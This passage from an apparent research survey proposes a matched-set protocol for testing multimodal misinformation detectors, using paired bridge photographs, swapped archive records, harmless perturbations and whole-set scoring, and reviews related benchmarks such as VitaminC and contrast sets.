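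The other weakness is a possible shortcut. In 140 of the 239 sets, the original evidence refuted the original claim. In those sets, the right label is "refuted" whenever the claim and evidence are both original or both newly written. A model that could recognise the new sentences could therefore get 58.6% of the sets entirely right by answering "refuted" whenever the two had the same origin, without comparing any facts. Nobody has shown that a model did this, but using equal numbers of sets of each kind, or writing all the sentences afresh, would remove the shortcut.

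Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, used Wikipedia's revision history as a large, natural source of changing evidence. Annotators examined 304,671 revised sentences and judged that 107,056 of the revisions changed a fact. They wrote claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes. For example, a revision raised the sales figure for Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the claim that Toyota sold fewer than 5 million of them went from supported to refuted. The annotators tried not to copy figures and phrases from the evidence, so that shared words wouldn't reveal the answer.

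When trained on FEVER alone, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, changed its verdict in only 56% of cases where the evidence reversed. Adding VitaminC to its training raised this to 86%. A larger version of ALBERT went from 65% to 91%. These figures count all changed verdicts, whether or not the new verdict was correct.

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a general form of such tests. A contrast set consists of a test item and slightly altered versions of it, which usually have a different correct answer. Experts make the alterations by hand, without looking at how a model responds. The main score, called consistency, is the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original.

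"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" presents contrast sets for ten datasets. One of these datasets, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence is true of two photographs. In one set, the sentence describes two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face. The altered versions replace the dogs with cats, change the number from two to three, or change one of the photographs.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Altered items | Whole sets |
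|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| NLVR2 | Is the sentence true of the photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |
| IMDb | Is the film review positive? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does the argument support the claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |

The researchers tested LXMERT on NLVR2. It got fewer than a third of the sets entirely right, though its 61.1% accuracy on altered items looks like only a moderate loss. Random guessing would get about 12% of the sets entirely right, as the average set has three items. The altered items weren't simply harder, since the researchers' own scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves.

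### What image-text benchmarks already do

Zeng and colleagues come closest to a matched set for news images by pairing authentic and edited photographs. But they don't add a second claim that is true of the edited picture, or any outside evidence.

In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered claims from scientific papers so that the accompanying figure and caption no longer supported them. They discarded claims that a model could verify from the caption alone. The best models scored up to 85.8% on simple alterations to medical claims but 61.6% on harder ones, such as moving a finding to a neighbouring part of the body. Because the figure and caption never change, the test can't show whether a model would change its verdict when given new evidence.

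Other datasets require a detector to locate the falsehood. *MiD-VLM* (2026) describes DGM4, in which a detector must identify the manipulated image region or text as well as give a label. *Towards Explainable Bilingual Multimodal Misinformation Detection and Localization* (2025) introduces another, with local edits to news pictures or to their Chinese or English subtitles.

No multimodal benchmark seems to combine matched sets, reversed evidence, harmless changes, missing evidence and whole-set scoring. The protocol that follows is therefore a proposal, and the expected results are predictions from its design. Its steps have these precedents:

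| Step | Closest published test | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Pair two images with two captions in all four ways | Schuster and colleagues, with text only | Equal similarity in true and false pairs |
| Reverse the evidence and keep the post | VitaminC, with text only | Evidence that is useless without the image |
| Make changes that shouldn't matter | Qian and colleagues; Ni | The same changes to every true and false item |
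| Withhold the decisive evidence | Ni, who made detectors answer anyway | "Not enough evidence" as the only correct answer |
| Remove the evidence that the detector cites | *Seeing the Edit*, for image editing | A separate score for citing the right evidence |
| Score whole sets | Gardner and colleagues | Sets that include both versions of the evidence |

### Two bridges, two captions and two versions of the evidence

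The example uses VERITE's photographs of the two collapsed railway bridges, one in Murmansk and one in Chile. Papadopoulos and colleagues do not name or date the Chilean bridge, so the captions differ only in the country. One reads "Photograph showing a collapsed railway bridge in Russia", and the other replaces "Russia" with "Chile". A test builder would have to confirm both locations before using the pictures.

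The detector also receives two short archive records, each containing a small copy of one photograph and a line giving its location. In the exchanged version, only the two location lines are swapped. The detector must answer "true", "false" or "not enough evidence", whichever follows from the records.

| Photograph | Caption | Correct records | Exchanged records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian bridge | Russia | true | false |
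| Russian bridge | Chile | false | true |
| Chilean bridge | Russia | false | true |
| Chilean bridge | Chile | true | false |

To answer correctly, a detector has to find the record with the same photograph and compare that record's location with the caption. Both versions of the records contain the words "Russia" and "Chile" and both pictures, so a detector gains nothing by searching the records for the caption's country. A detector that ignores the photograph, the caption or the records gets exactly four of the eight verdicts right.

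A detector also can't get all eight right by adding up comparisons between two inputs at a time. Let $I$ be the image, $C$ the caption and $E$ the records, and suppose the detector's score is

$$f(I,C,E) = a(I,C) + b(C,E) + c(I,E)$$

Each combination of image and caption is true with one version of the records and false with the other, so $a$ adds the same amount to the total score of the four true items as to that of the four false items. The same holds for $b$, because each combination of caption and records is true with one image and false with the other, and likewise for $c$. The two totals are therefore equal. But if the detector classified all eight items correctly, every false item would score above some threshold and every true item below it, so the false items would have the higher total. The detector can therefore get at most seven right. This extends the earlier result for additive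 models from two inputs to three.

Exchanging the records also removes much of the advantage a detector could gain from the similarity between image and caption. CLIP might rate the Russian photograph as closer to the Russian caption because of the landscape, but that would raise accuracy with the correct records and lower it equally with the exchanged ones. Test builders should still equalise similarity for the four items with correct records, since they will probably want to report those separately. They can balance each set in which the true pairs are more similar with one in which the false pairs are more similar by about the same amount. They should do this with several encoders, because a larger version of CLIP could separate many of the NewsCLIPpings pairs that a smaller one couldn't.

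A detector could pass this example by matching the photograph to its record and then looking for the same country name in the caption. That is a legitimate check for such a simple claim. The captions could test more than word matching if they used "in Europe" and "in South America" while the records still listed Russia and Chile.

### Changes that should leave the verdict alone

A detector that reacts to any change in its input would change its verdict when the records change, even if it wasn't checking the caption against them. To rule this out, the tester repeats all eight items once with "Oh no!" before the caption, once with the photograph saved at lower quality, and once with an extra record about a road bridge in another country. None of these changes affects the correct answer, so the verdicts should stay the same. The tester makes each change to true and false items alike so that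 it doesn't indicate which are false.

Generated additions to a photograph are less suitable as harmless changes. Zeng and colleagues used them in their control set, for example by adding a street vendor's cart to a picture of police in Bangkok. The cart fits the location, but a fact-checker could reasonably object that the photograph was doctored.

Some verdicts will change for no good reason. In *Seeing the Edit*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a photograph had been edited and to cite the regions that showed the editing. Re-saving the edited pictures as new files reversed 16.7% of its "edited" verdicts. A tester needs to measure this background rate and run unchanged items more than once, since many language models don't always give the same answer.

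### Removing the evidence

To test whether a detector recognises missing evidence, the tester deletes both location lines. This makes the two versions of the records identical, which leaves four items instead of eight, each with the correct answer "not enough evidence". If only one line were deleted, a detector might guess that the photograph without a location belongs to the other country. A detector that always abstains would get these four right, so a detector should get credit for them only if it also gets the original eight right.

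The tester can then check which evidence the verdict depends on. For the Russian photograph with correct records, the detector should cite the "Russia" line beside the copy of that photograph. If the tester removes this line, the answer should change to "not enough evidence". If the tester restores it and removes the other location line, the detector should return its original verdict.

That comparison matters because removing anything from a picture can change a model's verdict. When Nguyen and colleagues painted over the regions their model had cited in edited pictures, 76.6% of its verdicts changed, compared with 36.9% when they painted over random regions of the same shape. The verdicts evidently depended on the cited regions.

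The cited region mattered just as much when the model was wrong. For authentic photographs that the model had called edited, removing the cited region changed 67.6% of the verdicts, compared with 36.6% for a random region. The model's citations were a fairly good guide to what drove its verdicts, even though those verdicts were barely better than guessing overall (AUROC 53.1%). A tester therefore has to score both whether the detector cites the correct evidence and whether removing the cited evidence changes the verdict.

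A detector can point to a wrong flag on a uniform, because the flag occupies a definite part of the picture. But no small part of either bridge photograph shows which country it was taken in, so for that claim the detector should cite the matching record instead.

### What different detectors would score

The table gives the results the design implies for five simplified detectors. The wording classifier rejects alarmist captions and accepts calm ones. The similarity scorer accepts a pair if its image and caption are similar enough. The evidence reader uses the caption and the text of the records, but no pictures. The fourth detector relies on what it learned about the two bridges in training.

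| Detector | Items right, out of 8 | Sets of four entirely right | Pairs right with both versions of the records | Same verdict after adding "Oh no!" | Abstains without locations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| Wording classifier | 4 | 0% | 0 of 4 | No | No |
| Similarity scorer | 4 | at most 17% on average | 0 of 4 | Usually | No |
| Evidence reader without images | 4 | 0% | at most 2 of 4 | Yes | Yes |
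| Model relying on memory | 4 | 50% | 0 of 4 | Yes | No |
| Checker | 8 | 100% | 4 of 4 | Yes | Yes |

The similarity scorer's 17% is calculated on the assumption that equalising has left the four similarities in random order. Six different sets of two pairs could then score highest, and only one of those sets contains both true pairs. Even if the true pairs did score highest, the scorer's threshold would have to fall between them and the other two.

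The evidence reader's results are the most misleading. It passes both tests in the last two columns, and its verdict might change every time the locations are swapped. Suppose it always relies on the record listed first. If that record contains the Russian photograph, the reader classifies every item with that photograph correctly and every item with the Chilean one incorrectly. Its verdict reverses in every case but is right only half the time. A reversal should therefore count only if the verdicts before and after it are both correct.

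### Scoring whole sets

Accuracy on single items would hide much of this. An additive model can score 75% without getting any set of four entirely right. Independent coin flips get all four right in $0.5^4$, or 6.25%, of sets, and all eight right in 0.39%. Random choices among three answers would do worse.

Scoring by whole sets penalises occasional mistakes heavily, however. A detector that is right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would get every item right in 66% of sets of four and 43% of sets of eight. On the same assumption, a person who is right 95% of the time would get every item right in only 66% of sets of eight. Test builders should therefore publish human scores beside the detectors' scores, and report single-item accuracy too.

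The detector must judge each item in a separate session. If it received all four pairs together, it could infer that two must be true and choose the more plausible arrangement, which would raise its chance of success by guessing to 50%.

The number of sets needed depends on the question. Thirty can show that a detector does better than chance, because random guessing would get all four items right in six or more sets only about 1% of the time. Comparing two good detectors takes many more. If one gets 50% of sets right and the other 60%, a test would need roughly 385 sets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the two results are independent, so giving both detectors the same sets may reduce the number somewhat.

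The sample size is the number of sets, because items in a set share their pictures and captions. Sets that reuse a photograph aren't independent either. With 239 sets, as in the symmetric FEVER test, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about six points.

Gardner and colleagues usually needed one to three minutes per altered item, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000. Altering images can be cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 4,396 successful edits from 5,079 attempts, for about 643 yuan in total. Its instructions allowed only one local change per image, which had to make a different answer to a question about the picture clearly correct. Establishing where the photographs came from would take the most work in the bridge test. VERITE has 338 true pairs whose origins fact-checkers have already investigated, enough for at most 169 sets if every photograph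 had a suitable partner.

### Evidence that conflicts with memory

Because the exchanged records are false, a model that recognises the Murmansk bridge has good reason to reject a record that places it in Chile, and a fact-checker would want it to flag the error. DriftBench's planted titles showed the risk of a model accepting whatever it is given.

VitaminC deliberately uses the same conflict. It includes fictional evidence against true claims, such as the claim that a president honoured Tom Hanks, to test whether a model follows the supplied sentence or its memory. This is a fair test of whether the model reads evidence, as long as the instructions make clear that the verdict should follow from the evidence supplied. For the bridges, the tester could separately ask the model whether it has any reason to doubt the records, and leave that answer out of the score.

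Running every pair without records would also help. If a model still gives the right country for both photographs, the tester can report that set separately. New, unpublished photographs of similar places would be better. The builder would know where and when each was taken, no model could have trained on them, and neither version of the records would contradict anything a model had learned.

Changing a longer document takes more care than changing a location line. The real reports about the Murmansk bridge mention the Kola river and a Russian railway. If a tester changed only "Murmansk" to "Chile", a careful reader would notice that the rest didn't fit. The tester has to change every related detail or use a document short enough to contain none.

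### Traces left by editing

The bridge example needs no edited photographs because the tester only swaps whole pictures, but other sets do need them. For example, if two captions differ in which flag a crowd is carrying, there may be no two real photographs that differ only in the flag.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a useful quality check for such edits. Software marks the region that should change, and an edit passes only if the picture changes enough inside that region and very little outside it. But a picture can pass a check for visible changes and still carry a hidden trace of the editing.

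Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this with photographs altered by Google's image editor Nano-Banana. They tested how well detectors trained on its output could tell several versions of each picture from the original. All versions went through the same resizing and compression. The figures are AUROCs.

| Version compared with the original | TruFor | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Complete edited picture | 96.4% | 88.0% |
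| Edited picture with the visible change undone | 82.4% | 69.9% |
| Original with only the edited patch pasted in | 71.9% | 63.8% |
| Original with an unedited patch pasted in | 49.0% | 53.2% |

Both detectors found the picture with no visible edit more easily than the picture that contained little besides the edit, so they were mostly recognising the editing model. TruFor, a forensic detector, also fell from 94.1% on Nano-Banana's edits to 41.2% when a different model followed the same instructions on the same photographs.

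Matched sets reduce this problem because each picture appears in equal numbers of true and false items, so its traces alone can't reveal the label. The problem remains if the new caption was also written differently from the old one. A detector could then accept pairs in which both parts are original or both are new, as in the symmetric FEVER test. The same people should therefore write both captions, and both pictures should go through the same editor, with one given a change that doesn't affect whether either caption is true.

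Zeng and colleagues ran a partial version of this test with a control set of 200 claims whose pictures all came from one generator. Their detector reached a macro-F1 of 84.9%, about ten points below its score on the main test. CLIP scored 34.5% and rejected almost everything. The generator was also new to the detector, so the ten-point drop doesn't measure only the detector's reliance on a synthetic look.

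### Claims that no evidence can settle

For some claims, a tester can't write evidence that would show them to be true or false. For example, a caption may call a scene a disgrace or predict that a bridge will never reopen. These claims can't form matched sets, so they should stay out of the main score.

Other claims are true or false, but nobody can now find out which, such as a claimed date for an undated photograph whose only copy has lost its file data. These claims are useful for testing abstention if the test also includes similar photographs with good records. Otherwise a detector could learn to answer "not enough evidence" for any old, blurred picture.

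Records can also conflict. Cao and colleagues use a separate verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. In the bridge example, a tester could add a third record that shows the Russian photograph but places it in Chile. If nothing indicates which record is more reliable, a detector that picks one has drawn a conclusion the evidence doesn't support.

People won't always agree about which claims belong in these groups. When Ansari and colleagues had pairs of experts judge scientific claims from a figure and caption, agreement was 79.6% for general science and 65.4% for medicine. A whole-set score relies on every label in the set being correct, so builders should drop any set in which independent judges disagree about a label.

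### The objection that real posts look different

The bridge sets are simpler than real posts, which don't come with two tidy records and a caption that differs from another in one word. The evidence for real posts is long, incomplete and sometimes wrong, and finding it is often the hardest part. A detector could do well on the bridge sets and still be of little use to a fact-checker, because it might check claims when the relevant line is easy to find and otherwise rely on cues.

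That objection is right about what the test can't measure. Gardner and colleagues similarly note that contrast sets can show that a model has learned the wrong rule but can't confirm that it has learned the right one. The proposed test also can't estimate how many mistakes a detector would make on a platform, where the mix of claims is different. That would require a random sample of real posts.

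But testing on real posts isn't enough, since cues can accompany falsehood there too. The matched sets separate these cues from the evidence. A detector that does well on real posts but poorly on matched sets is probably relying on cues. One with the opposite results may be able to check evidence but not find it.

A detector may also fail on the matched sets for a simpler reason, such as an unfamiliar format. Testers can look for this by asking it simple questions about the records, such as which location accompanies a given photograph. If it can't answer those, its verdicts provide little evidence about whether it would check a claim in a format it could read.

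A tester could also make the sets more realistic while keeping their structure. *RW-Post* (2025) links real social media posts to the evidence Snopes used to assess them, so the tester could leave a post unchanged and alter only the decisive facts in a copy of its evidence.

There is some evidence from text that training on artificial contrasts also helps on other data. Adding VitaminC to FEVER in training raised the larger ALBERT model's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.9% on claims that other researchers had written to defeat FEVER systems, while its accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by only 0.4 points. This suggests that the model had learned more than VitaminC's format, but it doesn't show how the model would handle ordinary posts, because the claims written to defeat FEVER systems were contrived too. To check whether a detector has learned more than the format of its training data, a test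 needs sets that the detector hasn't trained on, preferably written by different people and about different kinds of fact.
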